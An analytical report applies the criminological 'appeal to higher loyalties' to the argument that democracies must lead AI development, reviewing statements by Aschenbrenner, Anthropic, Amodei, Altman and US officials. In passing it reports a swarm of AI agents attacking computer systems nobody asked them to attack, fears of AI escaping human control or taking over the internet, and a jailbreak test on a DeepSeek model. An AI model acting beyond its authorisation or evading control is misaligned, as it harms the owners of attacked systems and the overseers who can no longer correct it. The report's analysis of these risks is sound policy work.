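# Appeals to higher loyalties in the claim that democracies must lead AI development

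## What is an appeal to higher loyalties?

An appeal to higher loyalties is a defense for breaking a rule. The speaker accepts that the rule is a good one but claims that a duty to friends, a country or a cause mattered more in this case. The phrase comes from criminology. The American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza coined it in the 1950s to explain juvenile delinquency. It is one of their five "techniques of neutralization," which are justifications that let people break a rule they still believe in without thinking badly of themselves. Later researchers have applied the scheme to tobacco managers, murderers and governments.

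AI developers and government officials often argue that democracies must stay ahead in AI because an authoritarian lead, usually meaning China's, would be worse than the risks of going fast. This report calls that argument the leadership claim. Some of the people who make it also believe that the most capable AI systems carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. If they are right about that risk, a company that presses on for the sake of its country, or of democracy, endangers everyone for the sake of a smaller group, and its defence resembles the delinquent's, at least in outline.

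### Why people break rules they believe in

In the 1950s many criminologists thought that delinquents belonged to a subculture whose values reversed respectable ones. On this view, a boy stole because his friends thought stealing was right. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, gave four reasons to doubt this. Many delinquents feel guilt or shame when the police catch them, whereas a believer in an opposing code would feel indignation. They often revere honest people. They distinguish between people they may victimize and people they may not, with maxims such as "don't steal from friends", which suggests that they know stealing is wrong. And their families, even crooked ones, mostly share the general view that delinquency is bad. Sykes and Matza admitted that the evidence of guilt came largely from clinicians' impressions, and asked readers to treat it with caution.

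If delinquents do accept the rules, something else must explain why they break them. Sykes and Matza's explanation was that rules rarely bind in all conditions and serve instead as "qualified guides for action". The rule against killing does not protect an enemy in combat, but it does protect him once he is a prisoner. Criminal law is flexible in the same way. A defendant who proves self-defence, necessity or insanity escapes blame, though the law against the act still stands. Sykes and Matza argued that much delinquency rests on "an unrecognized extension of defenses to crimes", in which delinquents reason in much the same way but stretch the defences further than a court or the public would accept.

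Sykes and Matza also thought that such reasons could come before the act and help cause it, although people usually think of them as rationalizations that an offender invents afterwards to fend off blame. Ordinarily a person's conscience, and the disapproval he expects from others, hold him back. A reason that he has ready in advance deflects both, so he can act and keep a decent opinion of himself.

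They put this forward as a hypothesis, and it has proved hard to test because researchers mostly meet offenders after the offence. *Techniques of Neutralization and Identity Work Among Accused Genocide Perpetrators* (Bryant, Schimke and colleagues, 2017) notes that there is no definitive evidence on the order of events and that many scholars assume the techniques work both before and after the offence. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018) drops the distinction between neutralizing beforehand and rationalizing afterwards, because other researchers had come to use the two words interchangeably. It also notes how far the idea overlaps with similar ones, such as the psychologist Albert Bandura's "moral disengagement".

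Sykes and Matza sorted the reasons into five types and gave each a slogan:

- Denial of responsibility: the offender puts the act down to accident, or to forces beyond his control such as bad companions or a slum neighbourhood ("I didn't mean it").
- Denial of injury: he says that nobody came to real harm, so that stealing a car becomes "borrowing" it ("I didn't really hurt anybody").
- Denial of the victim: he says that the injured person deserved it ("They had it coming to them").
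- Condemnation of the condemners: he turns on his accusers and calls the police corrupt or the teachers unfair ("Everybody's picking on me").
- Appeal to higher loyalties: he puts the demands of a small group, such as his brothers or his gang, above those of the wider society ("I didn't do it for myself").

### The fifth technique

A boy might refuse to tell the police which of his friends broke into a shop. He may well think that people should help the police, but he also thinks that one should never squeal on a friend, and he cannot act on both beliefs. Sykes and Matza stressed that he rejects neither norm. He puts loyalty to his friend first and regrets that this means breaking the law.

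This makes the technique narrower than its name suggests. Many people break a law out of loyalty to something higher but have no guilt to neutralize, because they do not accept the law. Sykes and Matza mentioned conscientious objectors in the two world wars, early Christian sects and nationalists in the colonies, all of whom could go to prison convinced that they had done right.

The word "higher" is also a little misleading, since it refers to how the speaker ranks the loyalty, not to the size of the group. In the original theory, the speaker always favours a smaller group, such as a pair of brothers or a clique of friends, over society at large. Later writers have loosened this requirement. Bryant and colleagues define the technique by conflicting roles and "adherence to higher principles", without mentioning a smaller group. Breaking a rule for the good of all mankind would therefore count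 under their definition but not under Sykes and Matza's. The stricter definition is more useful for judging the leadership claim because it makes the complaint specific, namely that someone has favoured a smaller group over the larger one it belongs to.

The technique is persuasive because it sounds unselfish. Most people admire loyalty, and the conflict between friendship and law is familiar from novels and ordinary life. Sykes and Matza thought the delinquent was unusual only in how readily he resolves that conflict in favor of his group, which they called a difference "of degree rather than of kind".

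### From gangs to states

The sociologist Stanley Cohen applied the scheme to politics to study how people and governments live with the knowledge of atrocities. *States of Denial* (Cohen, 2001) distinguishes three kinds of denial. In literal denial, the speaker says the event did not happen. In interpretive denial, the speaker admits the event but disputes its name, so that torture becomes "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, the speaker admits both the event and its name but rejects the moral or political conclusion that others draw from it. Justifications belong to this third kind. Cohen had encountered all three in 1990, when he began research for the Israeli human rights organization B'Tselem on allegations that interrogators tortured Palestinian detainees. Officials and mainstream commentators replied that the torture had not happened, that B'Tselem was biased, that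 the treatment was not really torture, and that it was morally justified anyway.

Cohen argued, in his chapter on perpetrators and officials, that political accounts often share the inner logic and social function of ordinary ones, even though a car thief makes excuses because he knows he did wrong and a regime with an ideology announces its reasons proudly. An official says that what his men did cannot be called torture, much as a thief says that what he did cannot be called stealing. Most of Cohen's list consists of ideological versions of the five techniques. He also observed that the language a state uses to get people to do terrible things, or to keep quiet about them, later turns up in its replies to foreign critics. That fits Sykes and Matza's idea that the same reason can make an act possible beforehand and justify it afterward.

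When a state appeals to higher loyalties, the loyalty is to a nation or a creed rather than a gang. The Argentine junta of the late 1970s kidnapped, tortured and killed its opponents, and publicly presented this "Dirty War" as a defence of Western and Christian civilization. Hamm (2002), in a review of *States of Denial*, quotes Cohen's description of the junta's official language as "not merely ideological, but messianic", full of references to a sacred responsibility to eliminate opponents. This justification fits the fifth technique because it puts a duty to one civilization above a prohibition that protects everyone.

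Cohen saw a limit to the extension, however. Some perpetrators recognize no morality outside their own ideology. Hamm reports that Cohen thought these perpetrators needed no neutralization, because nothing troubled them. Cohen called this state moral indifference and added it to the list as a separate item. The junta's members were probably not indifferent in this sense. Cohen recounts that at their trial in 1985 they still denied every specific charge. Men facing prison have practical reasons to deny things, so the denials are weak evidence about their consciences, but they evidently knew that the ordinary rules condemned what they had done.

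### Justification or excuse?

Sykes and Matza used the word "justification" loosely for all five techniques, but philosophers use it more strictly. In his 1956 lecture "A Plea for Excuses", the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of answering an accusation. A person who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was wrong. A person who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong, or at least unfortunate, but denies full responsibility for it. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, the culprit has a justification if he dropped it to head off a quarrel, and an excuse if a wasp startled him.

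*Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) brought this distinction between excuses and justifications into sociology. Scott and Lyman define an "account" as a statement made to explain untoward behaviour. Their excuses include scapegoating and appeals to accident, biological drives, and a lack of knowledge or free will. Their justifications include the appeal to loyalties, denial of injury, denial of the victim and condemnation of the condemners. Of the original five techniques, only denial of responsibility is missing from the justifications, and it is plainly an excuse.

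This placement seems right, and how people respond to accusations offers some evidence for it. Bryant and colleagues read more than 10,000 pages of testimony from 27 men whom the international tribunal for Rwanda tried for their part in the 1994 genocide. For each day of testimony, they counted on average about three condemnations of the condemners and nearly two denials of responsibility, but only 0.3 appeals to higher loyalties. Their explanation is that defendants seldom admit the act, and a man cannot say he did it for his people without admitting that he did it.

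Bryant and colleagues' own examples of the technique are less convincing. In one, a former mayor recalled that the orders to put up roadblocks "came from above", so the people put them up. That is closer to an excuse, because he says he obeyed but does not claim that the roadblocks were right. Bryant and colleagues note the parallel with denial of responsibility. The two defences are easy to confuse in speech. "We had no choice" can mean that the speaker was not free to act otherwise, which is an excuse, or that every other option would have been worse, which is a justification.

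It matters whether a speaker disputes a norm's force or denies responsibility, because the two defenses fail differently. Kaptein and van Helvoort arranged neutralizations by how much each one concedes. A person who disputes the force of a norm has conceded the facts but can still fall back on denying responsibility. A person who starts by denying responsibility has already conceded that the norm was broken. People retreat in this order, though not always honestly. Someone who has said openly "I chose this, for my country's sake" did nothing wrong if that justification succeeds. If it fails, he cannot easily say that the choice was never his, because he has already claimed the act as his own.

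Calling a reason an appeal to higher loyalties describes its form but doesn't settle whether it is sound, and some higher loyalties do justify breaking a rule. A parent who breaks the speed limit to get a bleeding child to hospital puts family above a rule that protects everyone on the road, and most people would say the parent is right. Sykes and Matza said of two of their other techniques that they were studying how these work and leaving their validity aside, and Cohen allowed that even an implicatory denial may be "perfectly justified, both morally and factually".

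### The concept applied to AI

In the case of AI, the smaller group is a nation, most often the United States, or the bloc of democracies as a whole. The larger society is humanity, which includes the people of China and of the many countries with no frontier developer (a company building the most capable AI models). The rule is that one may not expose others to grave danger without their agreement. In ordinary life, a doctor needs a patient's consent before trying an experimental drug, and a factory owner may not store explosives beside a village just because the business is good for the town across the river. Few developers would reject the rule stated this way. A developer appeals to higher loyalties when it accepts the rule and accepts that the systems are dangerous, but says that the duty to keep democracies ahead takes precedence.

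Both admissions are necessary. A developer who thinks the danger is negligible doesn't need to appeal to a higher loyalty. In Sykes and Matza's terms, his defence is a denial of injury, and the argument with him is about the facts. It is easier to establish whether the reasons came before the act than it was for delinquents, because a company can publish its reasons before it trains its next model. But this doesn't show that the company acted for those reasons, since it might have gone ahead for profit anyway.

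The comparison is loose in some places. Cohen's regimes had already killed people, while the developer is accused of imposing a risk that may never turn into harm. The developer also endangers the group he says he is serving, since the citizens of the leading democracy would suffer along with everyone else from a loss of control. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. A gang's victims, by contrast, are mostly outsiders, and a boy who lies to the police for his friend does not endanger that friend.

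It is harder to tell whether the group is small enough to meet Sykes and Matza's strict definition. Suppose a democratic lead would also protect people in Lagos and Jakarta from authoritarian domination, meaning lasting rule over other peoples by an authoritarian state whose AI gives it decisive power. The developer could then say that he is loyal to humanity and is weighing one danger to everyone against another. Under the strict definition, that would not be an appeal to higher loyalties. It would be one if a democratic lead protected only people in democracies while the developer's AI endangered people everywhere.

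## What do people who say democracies must lead AI argue?

Whether the leadership claim puts a smaller group above humanity depends on whom a democratic lead would protect. People who make the claim give at least three reasons for it, often in the same paragraph. Some fear that a rival will outgun their own country. Some want elected governments to write the rules for AI. Others fear that AI would let a dictatorship control its people without soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the other two.

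### Three reasons to want a democratic lead

The national security argument draws on military history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the coalition in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive and might even let the leader find and destroy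 an enemy's nuclear submarines before they could fire.

The analogy depends on faster research quickly producing better weapons. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. A country could have the best model and still lack the means to build what the model designs. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which don't require factories.

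This reason appeals to the interests of one country's citizens, and at most those of its allies' citizens too. The country doesn't have to be a democracy, so a Chinese general could make the same argument for China. Some Americans who make the argument say openly whose interests they want to serve. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, said that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first".

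The argument from democratic values is about who makes the rules. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, starts from the idea that the political system where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for using it. Those rules will help determine whether the technology is safe and whose interests it serves, so Anthropic wants elected governments to set them. Aschenbrenner defends democracy more modestly. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers a system that lets people experiment and correct their mistakes. His argument is harder to dismiss as national pride because it doesn't assume that Americans have better values than anyone else.

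In principle, this reason appeals to everyone's interest, since the rules would affect everyone. But voters in Brazil or India, though they live in democracies, can't vote in the American elections that would decide most of the rules. If the United States led and shared none of its decisions, only Americans would have a democratic say in its rules.

The anti-authoritarian reason is that AI could make dictators much harder to overthrow. Dictators have always needed many people to spy and fight for them, and those people can refuse, desert or join a revolt. Anthropic argues that this dependence has limited the reach of authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may remove it. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police that obey a single leader perfectly, and lie detectors good enough to find every dissenter. Coups and uprisings, which have ended many dictatorships, would then become impossible, and the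 regime might last forever.

Anthropic's present-day example is Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. This is good evidence that software lets human enforcers do much more, but it doesn't yet show that a state can do without them.

A dictator's own subjects have the most at stake here. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Anthropic, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceding that "the Chinese people themselves" are the likeliest victims of AI-enabled repression in China. The essay objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make the country a threat to others. It is right to separate the two harms, because evidence that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) represses people at home is not by itself evidence that it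 would conquer anyone abroad. Anthropic's partial answer is that China exports its surveillance technology to other autocrats.

It is also unclear how much an American lead would help people in China. A government can watch its own citizens with the second-best AI. In the future Anthropic hopes for, China does not get systems comparable to America's 2028 systems until 2029 or 2030. A Chinese dissident would gain a year or two before her government had such systems, unless the democracies used their lead to win something more for her.

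### How the claim took shape

The three reasons were already being combined in July 2024, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an article in the *Washington Post* that presented a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI. Altman wrote that in the authoritarian future, nations or movements "that don't share our values" would "use AI to cement and expand their power". The first phrase appeals to democratic values, and the second refers to both repression at home ("cement") and threats to other countries ("expand").

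Altman insisted that there was "no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that he asked for better security, so that an American-led coalition would keep its lead; many more data centers and power plants; a diplomatic policy on AI exports and foreign investment; and new international bodies to set norms. Excerpts published by OODA Loop (2024) show he feared that authoritarian regimes, if they took the lead, would force American companies to hand over user data, and would find new ways to spy on their own citizens or build cyberweapons to use against other countries.

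Aschenbrenner's essay, a month earlier, had argued that a lead makes AI safer, a point missing from Altman's four steps. He accepted that superintelligence would carry extreme safety risks, and thought its builders might have to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control it. A country two years ahead could pause and keep its lead, but a rival would overtake a country only two months ahead. He described pausing in this way as being able to "cash in" part of the lead. He dismissed a safety treaty with China as fanciful, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Unlike the national security reason, this argument appeals to everyone's interest.

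Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from adversaries. The entente would use AI to gain military superiority. To draw in more countries, it would offer a share of AI's benefits to those that supported it. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* developed the idea into a coalition whose members share chips, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. Ideally, he wrote, the whole world would join. A coalition open to all countries has a better claim to serve humanity than one country's lead does, but its members would still work to keep countries outside it behind.

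In 2025 the claim entered official policy. In February Anthropic responded to an international AI summit in Paris by listing the need for democracies to keep the lead as one of the topics that deserved more urgency. In March OpenAI's submission to the White House contrasted democratic AI with the CCP's autocratic AI to support its requests for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted works. In July the Trump administration published the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full name begins "Winning the Race". It called for removing "red tape" to maintain global leadership in AI, and advised against sending federal AI funds to states with burdensome AI rules.

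The plan focuses mainly on national security, even when it discusses safety. It says that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes research to fix this because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The plan also refers to democratic values, mostly as "American values", which the administration wants the leading freely downloadable models to embody.

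### The claim in 2026

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed recent statement of this argument. It compares two scenarios. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028 and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting them faster in its economy and army and by selling cheap AI abroad. Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months" at the time of writing, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain.

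Anthropic's case rests mainly on chips. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Yet Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to their talent, but says they also smuggle chips, rent banned chips in data centers outside China and carry out "distillation attacks", in which they open thousands of fake accounts on American models and train their own models on the answers. It asks the US government to stop these practices and to promote American AI abroad. Anthropic never mentions in the paper that it competes with the Chinese developers it wants to hold back, so its figures are worth checking, though this doesn't make them false.

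Anthropic uses its own model Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, to show what a Chinese lead might have meant. The model can find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese developer had built such a system first, the CCP would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. The example is better than the usual talk of future weapons because the capability already exists. It also shows that a fairly short lead can matter, since defenders who get such a model first can repair their software before attackers have anything similar. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

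Anthropic makes a milder version of Aschenbrenner's safety argument. It argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse by people. They are weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers would lose control of their systems, which is the danger that matters most to the argument about pausing.

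In September, Amodei called for slower AI development in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development and could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

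The leadership claim still limits how far this plan would slow AI development, since Amodei would have the democracies slow by no more than their lead over China. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese projects to risk the misalignment that American companies are trying to prevent, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. If the Chinese projects escaped those risks, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

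In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators within companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So in his version of the claim, fear of China justifies going ahead only if there is a good chance of keeping control.

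President Trump's version has no such condition. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted it to stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he allowed for some guardrails but said people were raising dangers "that won't happen". On September 26, just after a summit with President Xi Jinping, he said the United States would not slow down, and likened the warnings about AI to what he called hoaxes, including climate change. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not cooperating with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

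In these remarks Trump relied almost entirely on the national security argument. He spoke of the United States and China, and did not mention democracy or the victims of repression. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was more cautious. He wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security.

Bessent stands between Trump and Amodei. In June he called a Chinese lead the biggest AI risk America faces (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Yet on September 20 he proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system days later. By November, Bessent also expected the two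 governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He evidently thought the United States could compete with China for the lead while cooperating with it on the dangers.

### One goal, opposite policies

All these people want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about almost everything else and have long argued over chips. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap, and Anthropic wants tighter controls. The Trump administration also restricts the most advanced chips, but it made an exception for Nvidia's powerful H200, according to a June 2026 report on the Chinese news site ifeng. People who want to sell China more chips can also appeal to the goal of keeping the United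 States ahead, because they fear that cutting China off will push it to build its own chip industry or find cleverer methods that need fewer chips. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that Chinese developers still name the chip shortage as their main constraint.

They split the same way on regulation. The 2025 plan treats rules as a handicap in the race. Amodei wants the government to test the most capable models and block the dangerous ones, as it does with aircraft, and thinks America is far enough ahead to do this. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all support a coordinated slowdown, while Trump and his allies consider the safety worries overblown or self-serving.

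AI now helps to build better AI, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Amodei gives it as his first reason to slow down, while Chris Brose, the president of the defense company Anduril, sees it as a reason not to. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the columnist Thiessen (2026) quotes Brose's argument that a country that fell behind in the Cold War could catch up by building more missiles, but a country that falls behind a self-improving AI may never catch up. Both inferences are reasonable, because self-improvement makes it worse to lose the lead and also worse to lose control. Which risk should weigh more depends on how likely each one is.

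Some advocates cite America's lead as a reason not to cooperate with China, while others cite it as a reason to talk. Trump would not cooperate with China because America is ahead. Anthropic thinks safety talks go best when America is far ahead, and Bessent, in the speech ifeng reported, said China was willing to discuss AI only because America was leading.

The goal of staying ahead is therefore not enough to determine a policy. One also has to say what the lead is in, how big it is, how fast it would shrink and how dangerous the technology is. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, schools and hospitals. Anthropic lists four fronts of competition, including how widely countries adopt AI, and ranks the capability of the best models first.

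### The argument step by step

Politicians and executives rarely set out the whole argument. In its strongest form it would run roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon, and whoever leads in it will gain a great military and economic advantage.
2. If an authoritarian state led, the result would be a grave and lasting evil.
3. If the democracies slowed down alone, an authoritarian state would take the lead.
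4. Democracies would use a lead better than an authoritarian state would.
5. Preventing an authoritarian lead is worth the extra risk that the democracies create by going ahead.
6. So the democracies, and the companies in them, may go ahead, and perhaps must.

Few people who follow AI now dispute the first half of premise 1. The second half is less certain, for the reasons Bauschard gives, but the argument can work with a weaker version. AI only has to matter enough that falling well behind would put a country at another's mercy, even if minerals and factories matter too.

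In premise 2, "lasting" matters as much as "grave". Many terrible regimes have fallen, and people could hope to outlive an AI-powered one if it would fall too. The anti-authoritarian reason explains why revolts and coups might stop working, and so why such a regime might last. But the premise is much weaker if the lasting evil would affect only people already living under the regime than if it would extend to other peoples, as authoritarian domination would. Even then, it is an open question whether authoritarian domination is as bad as losing control of AI, which could be just as permanent and could kill everyone.

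Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's argument. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China. If nobody could control such systems, the politics of whoever built them first would hardly matter. Amodei does address this in his passage on China, where he considers both cases. Either Chinese developers lose control, which is a disaster for everyone, or they keep it and the CCP gains a decisive weapon. His argument works only if the second case is fairly likely.

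Premise 3 is only about slowing down alone, so it is not an objection to a slowdown that China joins, and some people think China might join one. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told interviewers in September that he hoped for a mutual slowing. Slowing down alone also might not give China the lead. That depends on how far ahead the United States is and what keeps it ahead. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country's real advantage is about nine times as much computing power, which slower research would not remove.

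Premise 4 requires only that a democracy use its lead better than the alternative would, even if it doesn't use it well. This is a modest requirement, but it assumes that the lead would stay under democratic control. Amodei himself doubts that governments or companies can safely have full control of such systems. An army of drones could obey an unlawful order that human soldiers would have refused, whether the order came from Washington or Beijing. The anti-authoritarian reason therefore applies to the leading democracy too, and some of the best arguments for it also support limits on what that democracy may build.

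The word "extra" in premise 5 makes the argument stronger than it first looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that democratic developers run a 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if they hurry and a 4 percent risk if they are careful. If Chinese developers would otherwise get there first and run a 10 percent risk, hurrying prevents an authoritarian lead without adding to the danger. But if China is so far behind that careful democratic developers would still get there first, hurrying adds six percentage points of risk without preventing an authoritarian lead. Premise 5 therefore depends heavily on premise 3.

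Even if the argument's estimates added up in its favor, they would not quite settle premise 5, because most of the people who would bear the extra risk have not agreed to it. Someone who accepts every estimate can still ask how much risk loyalty to a nation or a political system can justify imposing on everyone.

The conclusion could also mean either that companies may build such systems or that they must. If they are merely permitted to, a company that declines does nothing wrong. If they have a duty to, as Altman suggested when he wrote that the leading nations and technologists "have a responsibility", a company that stops is letting down the free world. A premise about countries also doesn't justify a conclusion about any one company. The United States might keep its lead without Anthropic or without OpenAI, so each needs a further reason for taking part. Amodei's reason is that a careful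 company at the frontier pulls the others toward safer practices. That may be true, but it would be a reason to take part even if China had no AI. How much blame a developer still bears depends partly on whether its contribution to the lead was needed.

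## Do these claims fit the description?

In an appeal to higher loyalties, a speaker accepts a rule, puts a duty to a narrower group above it, and says he did not act for himself. People who want democracies to lead in AI often say one or two of these things. Fewer say all three, and some of those who do also give a reason unrelated to loyalty.

### Who accepts the rule?

The rule forbids exposing others to grave danger without their agreement. Amodei comes close to accepting it outright. In June he wrote that the evidence of AI's risks had become undeniable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he puts losing control of AI first in his list of risks, calls it "reckless" to build the technology too fast, and writes that society must have a say in how people use it.

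Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks his former colleagues say more in private than in public. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reprints his posts, in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives soften this for the press. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was well placed to hear what colleagues said privately, but outsiders can't check his account.

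Other advocates of an American lead don't think the danger is so serious. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on *When the Chips are Down*, a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim of the tech industry's lobbying, and quotes several of these advocates. One, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wrote an essay against safety regulation that ranked Chinese dominance above every other risk of AI. Another, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, dismissed as "a distraction" the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people at most tasks, is near. People who see no grave danger are denying injury rather than appealing to a higher loyalty.

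OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House is harder to classify. OpenAI (2025) mentions cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as national security risks and offers to work with the government on them voluntarily, but it never mentions loss of control. Someone who read only this document would not learn that anyone in the industry feared it.

### Whom do they put first?

The same speaker often names two beneficiaries. Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies should put American national security first, but in the same testimony he called the rivalry a contest "between systems of government, not peoples". He also described Chinese entrepreneurs whom Anthropic cuts off from its models as victims of the CCP. In its submission, OpenAI promises a brighter future "for all Americans" and ends by hoping for AI that benefits everyone. Treating any one of these phrases as the real motive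 would be arbitrary.

The companies also say they are not acting for themselves. Chhabra said Anthropic had put national security ahead of its near-term profit, and Amodei says it has tried to put prudence ahead of profit. But a boy who shields a friend from the police usually gains little, whereas an AI company that wins the race gains a great deal. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Amodei wrote of the industry as a whole that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and called this "the trap" that makes it so hard for civilization to restrain the technology.

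### Where the comparison breaks down

Sykes and Matza studied theft and vandalism, but building a frontier model is legal. Neutralization can still apply, since people can feel guilty about breaking a moral rule as well as a law, and researchers have found the same techniques among tobacco managers, whose business is also legal. But the difference changes what a critic has to prove, because the rule against endangering others lacks the clear boundary of a rule against vandalism. Everyone who drives a car endangers others a little, so a developer may accept the rule and honestly believe that his work stays within it.

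The other, more serious misfit is that many advocates say a democratic lead would serve everyone, including people in China. Anthropic writes that it is concerned about "the risks to humanity" from authoritarian systems that have frontier AI, and that a transition led by such regimes would probably go worse for their own citizens too. Someone who believes this is making an argument closer to the legal defense of necessity than to an appeal to loyalty, and whether it succeeds depends on whether its premises are true.

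But a reason about all humanity can be as convenient as one about the speaker's own country, and perhaps more so, because it sounds better. So even if the label doesn't fit, we can still ask whether the speaker holds the reason because he has thought about it or because it suits him.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a considered reason from a convenient one:

- Timing: did the speaker have the reason before he made the decision?
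- Cost: does he keep to it when it costs him something?
- Facts: does his conduct change when the facts change?
- Rivals: would he accept the same reason from a competitor or an enemy?

The answers are evidence about the speaker, not the argument. An umbrella seller has an obvious interest in forecasting rain, but the forecast may still be right. A speaker can also pass for the wrong reasons, for instance by making a small sacrifice to look sincere. Companies consist of many people, so a lobbyist's letter may be weak evidence of what the chief executive believes.

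### Did the reason come before the decision?

The claim entered American politics in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI already existed by then, so this argument cannot explain why its founders started it. The Chinese plan did give Altman a basis for concern, but a published plan to lead in AI is very different from a secret crash program to build AGI.

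Facebook does worse on this test. In 2018 the company was in trouble because the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square, which the article describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government. He may have changed his mind about China, but he gave his warning while Congress was considering regulating his company.

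Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, so the company's original purpose was safety. Some five years later, Amodei writes that from the beginning he has also weighed the danger that holding back would leave AI to authoritarian powers. His recollection may be accurate, but concern about China also became fashionable around the time Anthropic was founded. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China in particular.

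The timing test is weaker here than it looks. A frontier developer decides with every model whether to go on, so a reason first given after the company's founding can still precede the decision to build its latest system. Amodei set out his case for a democratic lead in 2024, before Anthropic trained its most dangerous models. Also, Sykes and Matza thought that neutralizations could come before the act. An early reason is therefore compatible with both readings, and the test is mainly useful for catching reasons that appeared late.

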